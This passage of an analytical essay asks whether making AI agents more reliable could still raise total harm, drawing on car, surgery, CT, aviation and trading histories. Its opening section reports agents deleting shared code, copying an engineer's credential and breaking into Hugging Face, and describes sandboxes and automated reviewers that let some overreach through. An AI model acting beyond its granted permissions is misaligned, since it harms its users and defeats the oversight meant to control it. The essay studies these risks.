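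### Losses, and ways to limit them

Agents with broad permissions have already caused losses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from an internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted versions of code from a shared server. Another copied an engineer's access credential to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic thinks these agents were trying to help but took more initiative than their users wanted. Agents can also gain access their users never granted, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

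*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them (28 per cent), the user had turned on automatic approval, which some programmers call "YOLO mode". Claude Code users had it on in 20 to 40 per cent of sessions, so 28 per cent is roughly what we might see if automatic approval made no difference. The two sets of data cover different products and the comparison is crude, but the 80 cases can't show by themselves that automatic approval is more dangerous.

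Manual approval may not add much protection. Claude Code's users accept 93 per cent of requests, according to Anthropic. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites earlier research on Android phones that found people paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them. Even an attentive user can't always tell what they are approving, because some requests don't make the effect of the action clear. This was the case in 31 of the 290 reports about files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains.

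Those who doubt premise 2 can reply that companies have other ways to control an agent. One is a *sandbox*, which confines the agent to certain files and network connections and lets it work freely within them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84 per cent, and adds that OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot use similar designs. The user approves far fewer actions, but the agent can reach less, so the user may well be safer than before. The protection fails if someone sets up the sandbox wrongly. Rules that always allow a certain action also reduce requests, but they increase what the agent can do unchecked.

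Permissions can also depend on the risk of each action. In the mode Anthropic describes, the agent can read files and edit its own project without asking, since the user can review and undo those edits. An automated reviewer checks riskier actions. The system also withdraws the broadest standing permissions a user has granted, and stops the agent if it keeps trying actions the reviewer has blocked. In a test on 52 real cases of overreach, the reviewer let 17 per cent through. Anthropic calls that a big improvement on no checks, but arguably a step back for someone who reads every request carefully. It advises against relying on the reviewer for high-stakes systems.

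*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that the coding agents in use already combine reusable permission rules with automated review. It also cites a study by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation. For example, permission to delete temporary files becomes dangerous if someone starts keeping the only copy of a report among them.

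There is some evidence that people give agents less freedom when the stakes are higher. One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* said they wouldn't use AI output directly for important work. The actions in Anthropic's sample were seldom both high-risk and highly autonomous, and some of the riskiest were probably security tests. But nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where a user can run the code to see whether it works and restore the old version if it doesn't. Users in medicine, law or finance will find it harder to check an agent's work or reverse its mistakes, so Anthropic suggests that trust may grow more slowly there. If so, agents could become much more reliable before people give them the most serious work.

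## Roads and surgery: falling rates with rising or unchanged totals

People have used AI agents for only a few years, so nobody can yet say whether the total harm from them will rise or fall. Cars and surgery have much longer records, and both went through periods when each use became safer but total deaths rose or hardly changed, as premise 3 predicts.

### American roads up to 1972

The first two columns of the table come from *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a yearly series from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). The last column comes from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), by NHTSA, the federal agency responsible for road safety.

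| | 1921 | 1972 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 55 billion | 1,260 billion | 3,324 billion |
| Deaths per 100 million miles | 24.08 | 4.41 | 1.10 |
| Total deaths | 13,253 | 55,600 | 36,640 |

Between 1921 and 1972, deaths per mile fell by 82 per cent, but total deaths rose more than fourfold to their highest level ever. Figures from before 1976 include people who died more than 30 days after a crash, which adds about 2 per cent to the 1972 total. If a mile of driving is one action, deaths per mile are the harm per action, p × L, which depends on how often people crash and how often a crash kills someone.

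A 23-fold rise in driving and an 82 per cent fall in deaths per mile are hard to compare directly. Logarithms put them on the same scale, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

ln(ratio of deaths) = ln(ratio of miles) + ln(ratio of deaths per mile)

For 1921 to 1972 this gives 1.43 = 3.13 − 1.70. On the logarithmic scale, the fall in the death rate offset 54 per cent of the growth in driving. To offset all of it, the rate would have had to fall to 1.05 deaths per 100 million miles, which is below the lowest rate on record, 1.08 in 2014.

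The population only doubled over those fifty years, so an American's yearly chance of dying on the road also rose, from about 12 in 100,000 to 26 in 100,000.

Better safety probably caused only a small part of the growth in driving. The number of registered vehicles rose elevenfold while the distance each one travelled doubled, so most of the growth came from more people owning cars. They had many reasons to buy cars, including higher incomes, lower prices and better roads.

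The elasticity condition also suggests that safety played a small part. Suppose a driver in 1972 would have paid $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, and spent 70 cents a mile on everything else, both in today's money. The risk of death then adds 44 cents a mile, which is 39 per cent of the full price. Safer driving alone would have raised total deaths only if the elasticity of demand was above 2.6. The threshold should be even higher, because the 44 cents includes the risk of death to pedestrians and others as well as to the driver.

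### What changed after 1972

Americans drove 2.6 times as far in 2025 as in 1972, but a third fewer of them died on the roads. Deaths per mile fell slightly faster before the 1972 peak in deaths than after it, by an average of 3.3 per cent a year compared with 2.6 per cent. Growth in driving slowed much more, from 6.3 per cent a year to 1.8 per cent.

| Average change per year | Miles driven | Deaths per mile | Total deaths |
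|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–1961 | +6.7% | −3.9% | +2.5% |
| 1961–1972 | +5.0% | −1.0% | +4.0% |
| 1972–1992 | +2.9% | −4.5% | −1.7% |
| 1992–2025 | +1.2% | −1.4% | −0.2% |

Progress on safety had almost stopped in the 1960s, and for a few years deaths per mile went up. If deaths per mile had kept falling by only 1 per cent a year after 1972, while growth in driving slowed as it did, about 81,000 people would have died in 1992 instead of 39,250. If safety had improved as it did but driving had kept growing by 5 per cent a year, about 58,000 would have died, slightly more than at the peak. Bringing the total down therefore took both faster progress on safety and slower growth in driving.

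Several things made driving safer. In 1966 Congress passed the law that led to the first compulsory federal standards for vehicles, whose benefits Peltzman disputed. The standards applied to new cars, so they took years to reach most drivers. Engineers built more divided highways and put up guard rails. States toughened their drink-driving laws and, under pressure from Congress after 1984, raised the drinking age to 21. Better ambulance services and trauma care saved people who would once have died of their injuries, which lowered L without preventing crashes. These changes overlapped, so we can't tell from national totals how much each contributed.

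Growth in driving slowed at least partly because so many people already had cars. The country had one registered vehicle for every ten people in 1921, nearly six in 1972 and nearly nine by 2024. The constant-elasticity model leaves out this saturation, which took most of a century.

Since 1992, road deaths per mile have fallen by 37 per cent, but driving has grown by 48 per cent, so annual deaths have fallen by only about 7 per cent. According to the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, deaths fell by another 2 per cent in the first half of 2026, although Americans drove slightly more.

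Splitting road deaths into miles driven and deaths per mile doesn't show what caused a change, because one can affect the other. In 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home, Americans drove 11 per cent less but road deaths rose by 7 per cent. Emptier roads probably let the remaining drivers go faster. In 1974, after oil supplies tightened and the government imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, driving fell by only 2.5 per cent but deaths fell by 16 per cent.

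### Gallbladder surgery in Maryland

After 1989, surgeons quickly switched from removing gallbladders through a large cut in the abdomen to keyhole surgery, which needs only small cuts and a camera. Steiner and colleagues (1994), in *Surgical rates and operative mortality for open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Maryland*, followed the switch using discharge records from all 54 of the state's acute care hospitals. The share of patients who died in hospital fell by a third, from 0.84 per cent in 1989 to 0.56 per cent in 1992. But the age-adjusted rate of operations rose by 28 per cent, from 1.69 per 1,000 residents in 1987–1989 to 2.17 in 1992. Steiner and colleagues concluded that total deaths had not fallen, because surgeons were operating on more people.

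That conclusion is a little too strong. Multiplying the two changes gives 1.28 × 0.67 = 0.86, or about 14 per cent fewer deaths per resident. Operations would have had to rise by 50 per cent to cancel out the fall in mortality per operation. Steiner and colleagues found no statistically significant change in deaths, but a fall that small is hard to detect when so few people die. Maryland had about 4.8 million residents, so the published rates imply roughly 68 deaths a year before the switch and 58 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Total deaths may have stayed level or fallen modestly, and a large rise seems unlikely.

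The fall in mortality also does not measure how much safer the operation became, because keyhole patients tended to be younger than open-surgery patients and fewer of them had an acutely inflamed gallbladder. If the operation had become no safer for the kind of patient who had it before, and none of the extra patients had died, average mortality would still have dropped to 0.65 per cent, a drop two thirds as large as the one recorded. The same thing happened in the earlier example of an AI system whose users added 99 million easy actions.

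Keyhole surgery was probably safer, though. After adjusting for differences between patients, Steiner and colleagues found that the odds of death were 78 per cent lower with keyhole surgery than with open surgery. Some of that gap could still be due to surgeons keeping open surgery for difficult cases, because discharge records may not show everything that made a case difficult.

Fear of the operation is more likely to have reduced demand for surgery than fear of crashing is to have reduced driving. At $10 for each one-in-a-million chance of death, a 0.84 per cent risk is equivalent to a cost of $84,000, or $8,400 for a patient who takes only a tenth of it seriously. Most younger patients faced a much smaller risk, and many may not have known what it was. But keyhole surgery also made recovery easier. In Ontario the average hospital stay, adjusted for the mix of patients, fell from 7.5 days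 to 2.6 in four years. Because surgery became safer and recovery became easier at the same time, we can't tell which change brought in the extra patients.

Some of those patients clearly benefited. Urbach and Stukel (2005), in *Rate of elective cholecystectomy and the incidence of severe gallstone disease*, examined Ontario from 1988 to 2000. Planned operations rose by about a third after keyhole surgery arrived in 1991, and severe gallstone disease became 10 per cent less common. The decline came entirely from an 18 per cent fall in acute gallbladder inflammation. The other two complications studied, pancreas inflammation and bile duct infection, did not become less common overall. Steiner and colleagues counted only deaths during hospital stays for the operation, so their total would not reflect any deaths from untreated gallstones that the extra surgery prevented.

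Other patients may have had little to gain. Pulvirenti, Toro and colleagues (2013), in *Increased rate of cholecystectomies performed with doubtful or no indications after laparoscopy*, reviewed 831 keyhole operations at one hospital in Sicily and argued that easier surgery had led to overtreatment. The operations all took place between 1999 and 2008, long after the technique arrived, so the sample can't show directly how far surgeons had lowered their threshold for operating. If a patient's gallstones would never have caused trouble, even a very safe operation adds risk for no benefit.

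### CT scans

A CT scanner uses X-rays to make a detailed picture of the inside of the body, and the radiation slightly raises the patient's chance of cancer. If that increase is proportional to the dose, total harm depends on the number of scans times the average dose.

Americans had about 3 million CT scans in 1980 and 93 million in 2023. The average dose would have had to fall by 97 per cent to cancel that growth. Improved scanners have lowered the dose for many kinds of scan, but by much less than that. The total radiation dose from CT has therefore almost certainly risen. A change in the average dose, like the change in surgical mortality, would partly reflect a different mix of patients, and also of the body parts scanned.

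*Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* (Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the CT scans done in 2023 will eventually cause about 103,000 cancers, or roughly one for every 900 scans. If scanning continues at this rate, CT could account for about 5 per cent of new cancers, according to a summary by Allen Shaughnessy, an editor at *American Family Physician*.

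The 103,000 cancers are projected from a risk model, not counted in patients. Critics of such models point out that much of the evidence on radiation and cancer comes from people who received higher doses, notably survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. The risk from a single scan may be smaller than a straight-line extrapolation from those doses implies. Shaughnessy gives a 90 per cent uncertainty range of 96,400 to 109,500, which is surprisingly narrow for such an uncertain question. It reflects uncertainty within the model and gives little indication of whether the model itself is right.

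The projection also covers only one year of scans, and Smith-Bindman and colleagues took their doses from scans recorded between 2018 and 2020. So it estimates how much harm CT does now, and doesn't measure whether lower doses led doctors to order more scans. Lower doses seem unlikely to be the main cause of the growth. A cancer may appear decades after a scan, and usually nobody can tell which scan caused it, so few patients would notice that the risk had fallen. CT became faster and more useful, and doctors found more reasons to order it. Many of those scans caught a bleed or a tumour in time to treat it, and the 103,000 figure doesn't subtract the lives they saved.

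### What the cases share and how to choose them

All three technologies had large unmet demand. Most Americans had no car in 1921, many people with gallstones had not had surgery, and doctors had few other ways to see inside a patient without operating. AI may be at a similar stage. Driving grew by 6 or 7 per cent a year in the fastest decades in the table, while token use on OpenRouter grew 44-fold in less than a year. Even if only a small part of that growth is new work with serious stakes, failure rates would have to fall far faster than deaths per mile ever did to keep total harm from rising.

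The cases offer less support for the idea that safety itself drives the growth. Surgery is the only one where fear of harm could plausibly have kept a large share of patients away, and even there easier recovery could explain much of the rise.

These cases are also a biased sample. Roads, gallbladder surgery and CT scans are well known in this debate because their totals rose or failed to fall, so they show that premise 3 can hold but not how often it does. If 100 technologies became safer and total harm rose in ten of them, accurate descriptions of three of those ten could still badly mislead readers about the odds.

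The result also depends on the place and period studied. In Alberta, gallbladder operations rose only from 23.1 to 25.1 per 10,000 people in the four years when keyhole surgery spread, according to *Cholecystectomy also on rise in Alberta* (1996), a letter to a medical journal. If mortality fell there as much as it did in Maryland, total deaths dropped by more than a quarter. Japan's road deaths peaked in 1970, around the same time as America's, but by 2008 deaths per resident had fallen by three quarters in Japan and by only about half in the United States. A study of American roads in 1972 would have had fifty years of evidence that deaths rose as driving became safer, but the total began to fall soon afterwards.

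A fairer test would choose technologies by how much safer they had become, before looking at the total harm they caused. Commercial aviation would certainly qualify, and its accidents fell while traffic grew.

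## Commercial aviation: cutting total accidents while traffic grows

Aviation once fit premise 3 but is now the strongest counterexample to it. According to FlightGlobal, the risk per flight was slightly lower in the 1990s than in the 1980s, but there were more fatal accidents and more people died. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the accident rate had hardly changed in two decades, while passenger numbers had more than doubled. Since then, airlines, manufacturers and regulators have cut the risk much faster than traffic has grown, so total accidents have fallen.

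### The projection of a crash every week

In 1997 the world's airlines met in Amman, worried that major jet crashes could rise to an average of one a week. The worry was based on traffic doubling by 2010, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World Airlines Meet to Discuss Safety*. The airlines' trade association, IATA, had counted 19 aircraft losses in 1996. At the same rate, twice the traffic would mean 38 losses a year, or one every ten days. To reach one a week, traffic would have had to grow 2.7-fold, or someone would have had to count losses more broadly than IATA did. Only 12 of the 19 losses had killed anyone, so with doubled traffic, fatal crashes would happen about every two weeks. *Are We Destined to Die in the Air?*, also in the Los Angeles Times, reported a similar forecast in 1991 of a major accident every two or three weeks soon after 2000.

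Weener (1992), a safety engineer at Boeing, had made a milder forecast in *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate*. He reported that the world's jets had suffered about 1.5 *hull losses* per million flights for the previous 15 years. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or leaves it not worth repairing. He expected the rate to fall slowly as new aircraft replaced old ones, but thought growing traffic could still add five accidents a year by 2005. He urged the industry to keep the yearly count level, because the public would see a rising count as worsening safety.

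At 1.5 hull losses per million flights, about 35 million flights a year would produce one loss a week. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives 33.1 million flights for 2025, so the old rate would have produced about 50 hull losses that year. There were six, or seven including an Air India crash that Boeing has not yet counted. The projection was roughly right about what a constant rate would lead to, but 15 years early.

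### Targets for rates and targets for totals

If traffic triples, the accident rate has to fall by two thirds to keep total accidents the same. More generally, if traffic grows by a factor of g, the rate has to fall to 1/g of its starting level. A target for the rate alone therefore doesn't limit the total. After an 80 per cent cut in the rate, for example, total accidents are lower if traffic has doubled but higher if it has grown more than fivefold.

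The United States set its safety target as a rate. After two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people, President Clinton set up the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security under Vice President Al Gore. Its *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) appeared the following February. The commission wanted to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80 per cent in ten years, which would take more money than the government was then spending, according to Government Executive's *Flight Safety Worth the Price* (1997).

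In 2000 GAO, an investigative office of the US Congress, estimated that fatal commercial accidents would rise from six a year in the mid-1990s to nine by 2007 if flying grew as forecast and the accident rate stayed the same. Cutting the rate by 80 per cent would mean about two a year instead. With the expected growth, a target that limited only the rate would therefore have cut the total by 70 per cent from its mid-1990s level.

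When the ten years ended in September 2007, the rate had fallen by about 65 per cent, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007). But the rates the newspaper gives, one fatal accident in nearly 2 million departures in 1997 and one in about 4.5 million in 2007, imply a fall of less than 60 per cent. By either figure the industry missed its target, but total accidents still fell because American traffic did not come close to doubling.

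European planners set a target for total accidents. The objective of the European air traffic strategy, quoted in Eurocontrol's *EATMP Safety Policy* (2001), was that the number of accidents and serious incidents caused by air traffic management should not increase and should fall where possible. This covers a collision after a controller's mistake but not a crash after an engine failure. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which manages Europe's programme to modernise air traffic control, aims to reduce the risk per flight hour enough that the yearly number of fatal accidents caused by air traffic management does not rise, however much traffic grows.

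Later targets also included both rates and totals. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which American regulators and airlines formed after the 1997 report, set out to halve the risk of death on US commercial flights between 2010 and 2025, which is a rate. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, aims for a total of zero deaths in commercial aviation by 2030. No fatal accident rate above zero would guarantee that. Boeing counted 31 fatal accidents in the ten years to 2025, or about three a year. The average would have to fall to about 0.7 a year to give even a 50 per cent chance of a year without one.

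### Why Europe wanted a tenfold gain

A collision takes two aircraft, so the number of possible collisions depends on the number of pairs. Ten aircraft in the same airspace make 45 pairs, and 30 aircraft make 435. If each pair is as likely to collide as before, tripling the traffic multiplies total collisions by about nine and makes each flight about three times as likely to end in one. To keep the total constant, controllers and their equipment would have to cut each pair's chance of colliding to about a ninth.

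This square rule doesn't apply to every accident. A crash into a mountain involves only one aircraft, so tripling the traffic would only triple such crashes. The rule also depends on the extra flights sharing the same airspace at the same times. If they use new routes or quiet hours, fewer of the new pairs come close to each other. The rule could also apply to AI agents working in the same market or computer system, because the number of pairs that could interfere with each other grows faster than the number of agents.

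*2020 Foresight*, a paper on the safety of the European programme, uses the square rule. European air traffic control needed 1.7 times as much capacity by 2020, and 1.7 squared is about 3, so the paper concludes that the risk per flight had to fall threefold for most types of accident. But with 1.7 times as much traffic, a threefold fall in the risk per flight would cut total accidents by 43 per cent rather than hold them constant. The threefold figure makes more sense as the improvement needed in the control system itself, because without any improvement there would be 1.7 times as many flights, each 1.7 times as risky.

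*SESAR's ATM Target Concept* (Brooker, 2008) lists the programme's paired goals for capacity and safety, which fit the square rule. Planners wanted 73 per cent more capacity and three times the safety by 2020, then three times the capacity and ten times the safety in the longer term. If traffic tripled and collisions followed the square rule, a tenfold safety gain would leave total collisions only about 10 per cent lower than at the start. Airport Technology reported that the safety goal meant a lower risk of collisions, of aircraft flying into the ground, and of vehicles or aircraft entering a runway by mistake, rather than a tenth as many accidents.

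The planning documents differ on how firm these goals were. *The ATM Target Concept* (SESAR Consortium, 2007) describes the safety target for 2020 as "not defined" and refers to the threefold gain in capacity and the tenfold gain in safety as expectations. IATA later presented both as goals for 2020, although the consortium had meant the safety gain for the long term.

A tenfold gain would also be almost impossible to confirm by counting accidents. The consortium put the existing rate of accidents attributable to air traffic management at 1.5 per 100 million flight hours. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was ten times lower, aircraft would have to fly two billion hours without such an accident. By Boeing's count, the world's large commercial jets have flown 1.97 billion hours since 1959. Planners therefore have to rely on near misses and other incidents, which are much more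 common. But fewer near misses may not mean fewer crashes if the remaining ones are more likely to end in a crash. The consortium noted that planners first needed an agreed model of how incidents relate to accidents.

### Results by decade

The table compares the last two decades of flights by large commercial jets. Boeing gives the accident counts for 2016–2025 and the percentage changes. The number of departures is derived from Boeing's regional figures, and the earlier column is estimated from the percentage changes.

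| | 2006–2015 | 2016–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures | About 235 million | About 285 million | +22% |
| All accidents | About 385 | 306 | −20% |
| Hull losses | About 160 | 81 | −50% |
| Fatal accidents | About 60 | 31 | −50% |
| Fatal accidents per million departures | About 0.27 | About 0.11 | −60% |

Deaths have also fallen. Weener put them at nearly 600 a year from the mid-1970s to 1990, while Boeing counts 1,115 deaths on board in 2016–2025, or about 110 a year. Its count excludes hijackings, sabotage and military attacks. Safety also improved outside rich countries. In Asia and the Pacific, fatal accidents fell from 0.69 per million departures in 1996–2005 to 0.08 in 2016–2025.

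Flights rose by 22 per cent, so the fatal accident rate had to fall by only 18 per cent to keep total fatal accidents constant. It fell by 60 per cent. On the logarithmic scale used for American roads, where safer driving offset 54 per cent of the growth in mileage up to 1972, safer flying offset the growth in flights more than four times over. This was easier because traffic grew slowly. The pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet in 2020, and traffic took years to recover.

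Greater safety probably did little to increase flying in this period. If the average flight carried 100 people, a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was about one in 26 million. At $10 for each one-in-a-million chance of death, as before, avoiding that risk is worth about 40 cents. Removing it would lower the full price of a $200 flight by 0.2 per cent, so demand would hardly change even if it were very elastic.

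Traffic could still grow faster than safety improves. In 2020 the Performance Review Commission, which reviews European air traffic management, warned that even maintaining existing safety levels would be extremely demanding as traffic rose.

### The crashes of 2024 and 2025

In December 2024 a Jeju Air jet crashed at Muan in South Korea, killing 179 people. In January 2025 a regional jet approaching Washington collided with an army helicopter, and all 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the first major crash of an American airliner since 2009. Later that year, a cargo jet crashed on take-off from Louisville, killing 14 people, and another ran off a runway in Hong Kong, killing two. Boeing lists the three 2025 crashes as the year's only fatal accidents, with 83 deaths in total.

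Boeing's list leaves out the worst crash of 2025. In June an Air India jet came down just after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. When Boeing published its summary, the accident's official category was still "unknown or undetermined", which Boeing excludes. Including the crash raises the year's deaths from 83 to 343, so comparisons of yearly totals depend on which accidents each total covers.

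Four fatal accidents in 2025 is an ordinary number, even counting the Air India crash. If the underlying average is 3.1 a year, chance alone will produce four or more in over a third of years. But if the average had doubled, there would still be a one-in-four chance of seeing four or fewer. So the 2025 count gives no reason to think flying has become more dangerous, but it doesn't rule that out. Deaths are an even noisier measure because they depend heavily on how many people are aboard the aircraft that crash. The aircraft in the 2025 accidents included a jet carrying 242 people and a cargo plane carrying three.

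A single crash can still expose a specific weakness. After the Washington collision, investigators found that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile and 400 feet of altitude of each other more than 15,000 times in about three years. The authorities had not acted in time on these warning signs in the data.

### What made this possible, and whether AI has it

Authorities have to investigate serious crashes, and a lesson from one crash can protect every similar aircraft. For example, crews in the United States used to fly working aircraft into the ground several times a year. In 1975 the federal regulator ordered airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when the ground is too close. According to Weener, these crashes dropped to zero and stayed there for years. Because the early devices gave so many false alarms, some pilots lost vital seconds checking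 whether a warning was real, and manufacturers improved the devices in response.

AI has no equivalent of a national crash investigator. California requires the largest developers to report their most serious incidents to the state, but companies still do most of the investigating themselves and largely decide what to publish. Anthropic's account of its own agents' mistakes was useful, but outsiders couldn't check whether it had left out worse ones.

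Airlines also learn from flights that land safely. Weener describes an airline that examined recordings from 2,100 flights and found 265 approaches in which pilots had exceeded set limits. The airline could then retrain crews before anyone crashed. He warned that this works only if managers don't use the recordings to punish pilots. Companies also need to share lessons, because a change in one part of the system can cause trouble in another. For this reason, airlines, manufacturers, pilots, controllers and regulators had to work together, according to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine.

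AI companies could do this at least as well, since they can log every action an agent takes. But competing firms have no routine system for sharing reports of their failures, and a log helps only if someone recognises the mistake. A subtle error in a legal document could go unnoticed for years, unlike a payment to the wrong account, which a bank would notice.

Aircraft need approval before they carry passengers. Eurocontrol's policy also calls for air traffic services to assess every new system or significant change and to keep the evidence for as long as the system is in use. AI faces comparable checks in a few uses, such as medical devices, but developers don't need a regulator's approval to release a general-purpose model in the United States or the European Union. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra based on its own tests, and another company might have released a similar model.

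Regulators can also reach most of the world's fleet through a few manufacturers. Boeing alone built about 46 per cent of the large jets in service. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, but thousands of others build agents on top of them, and open-weight models handle much of the work. Regulators can ground every aircraft of a design that has a dangerous flaw, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

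Aircraft change slowly enough for experience to accumulate. The three aircraft in the fatal accidents on Boeing's 2025 list were 20, 32 and 34 years old. Developers replace AI models within months, and each replacement makes the previous safety record less useful. Faster change also has an advantage, because a company can correct a model it hosts for every user in a day. By contrast, in 1992, 17 years after the American order, Weener was still urging airlines outside the United States to finish installing the ground warning device.

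Finally, airlines had a reason to care about total accidents and not just the rate, because they believed that too many crashes would drive passengers away even if each flight was safer than before. That fear may have been enough to motivate them, though it is less clear that passengers do stay away. International traffic grew by 8.4 per cent in 1996, the year of the two crashes that led to the American commission.

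This incentive is weaker for AI companies. An airliner crash kills the airline's own customers and staff and makes international news. Harm from AI will often fall on people who never chose to use it, in many small incidents that nobody adds up. A major failure could still frighten customers away, but a steady rise in minor ones might not.

Total harm from AI might rise even if its reliability improved as much as aviation's safety did, because AI use is growing much faster than air traffic. The hull-loss rate for jets fell by about 80 per cent between 1990 and 2016–2025, which would offset a fivefold rise in traffic. If the number of AI actions with serious stakes doubled every year, it would grow more than fivefold in under three years.

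## Algorithmic trading and failures that happen together

Total expected harm, p × N × L, is an incomplete measure when failures happen together, as they easily can with computer programs. Adding up accidents gives a fair picture of the danger from airliners because they usually crash one at a time.

Suppose 1,000 firms each run an AI system that has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious failure in any year. Together they should expect an average of one failure a year, but if all the systems share one flaw, many could fail in the same year and none in most other years.

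| Failures in a year | Chance if independent | Chance with one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 99.9% |
| 1 to 4 | 63% | 0 |
| 5 to 9 | 0.4% | 0 |
| 10 or more | About 1 in 9 million | 0.1% (all 1,000 fail) |

With the shared flaw, there is a 98 per cent chance of no failures in 20 years. A long clean record is therefore weak evidence of safety if the systems share a flaw.

Correlation leaves the expected number of failures unchanged, but it can raise the expected harm if failures do more damage when they coincide. When one hospital's computers go down, its neighbours can take its patients only if their own computers still work. Suppose a failure costs $1 million by itself and $10 million per firm when all 1,000 firms fail together. The expected loss is about $1 million a year with independent systems and $10 million a year with the shared flaw.

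This means better reliability can raise total harm even if nobody uses AI more or gives it more serious work. Suppose the 1,000 firms start with 1,000 different systems and then all switch to the best one, which is twice as reliable. Expected failures halve, but they now all happen together, so the expected loss rises from $1 million to $5 million a year.

Systems can also do harm together when none of them has failed. As with aircraft that might collide, N systems make N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If s is the chance that a given pair does harm by interacting, and each such event costs L, then

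H = pNL + s × N(N − 1)/2 × L

Suppose s, the chance that a given pair of systems has an interaction failure, is one in a million per year. With 1,000 systems there are 499,500 pairs, so we expect about half an interaction failure a year, as well as one ordinary failure. With 10,000 systems that are each ten times more reliable, we still expect one ordinary failure a year, but about 50 interaction failures. Most real systems never interact, so this formula would exaggerate the problem for, say, 10,000 separate payroll systems. It is more relevant to financial markets, where every program responds to the same prices and helps to set them.

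### The growth of trading by computer

In *algorithmic trading*, a program decides when to trade, at what price and in what quantity. *High-frequency traders* use very fast programs to buy and sell all day, and usually hold what they buy for seconds or minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that in early May 2010, 16 high-frequency accounts out of about 12,000 accounts did 34 per cent of the trading in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares.

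Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) found in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* that algorithmic trading makes trading cheaper by narrowing the gap between the prices at which people can buy and sell, especially for shares in large companies. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to publish its best prices automatically, which gave algorithms fresher information. It made the change for some stocks before others, so the economists could separate the effect of the change from general trends. They left open whether algorithmic trading would help as much in a turbulent or falling market.

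### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American agencies that regulate futures and shares.

Investors were already nervous that afternoon because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's total trading volume, regardless of price. Over the three previous days, about 5,900 contracts had traded per minute on average. At that rate the program would have sold about 530 a minute and taken more than two hours to finish.

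High-frequency traders were among the first to buy the contracts. About ten minutes later they began selling hard to reduce their holdings, according to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010). They also bought and resold contracts among themselves, which the regulators compared to passing a hot potato. All this trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

If investors trade 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If high-frequency traders also pass another 20,000 back and forth among themselves, the program sells 3,600 instead, even though nobody is any more willing to hold the contracts. On the day, the program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, roughly five times as many per minute as it would have sold at normal volume.

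Others were selling too. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts in those 13 minutes, while those adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The price fell by about 5 per cent, nearly all of it in the last four and a half minutes. By then, buyers were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

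At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

Many individual shares and funds kept falling because buyers had withdrawn from those markets too. Some of the selling came from small investors' *stop-loss orders*, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled those trades. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

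Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records identifying every account in the E-mini market, concluded that high-frequency traders hadn't caused the crash but had made it worse. These traders tended to buy the last contracts on offer at a given price just before the price rose, and to sell to the last buyers just before it fell. On the three calmer days, when the price rose by the smallest possible step in a second, they bought about 32 more contracts than in a second when it didn't move. Traditional market makers, who stand ready to trade with anyone, traded against the price rise, buying about 14 fewer.

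In the journal version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues report that high-frequency traders responded to prices during the fall just as they had on the previous days. This behaviour was harmless in an ordinary market but did harm during the fall. All the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

Some dispute that the fund's program started the crash. The data company Nanex argues that the program never placed orders to sell immediately at whatever price was available, but Menkveld and Yueshen studied its trades and found that half of its orders were of that kind. Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential account-level data, so outsiders can't easily check their results.

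The fund's program ignored the price, which was arguably a design flaw. But it followed its instructions, and it might well have finished without trouble on a calmer day. Testing each program separately could have shown that they all worked as intended.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a single faulty program caused the firm's disaster.

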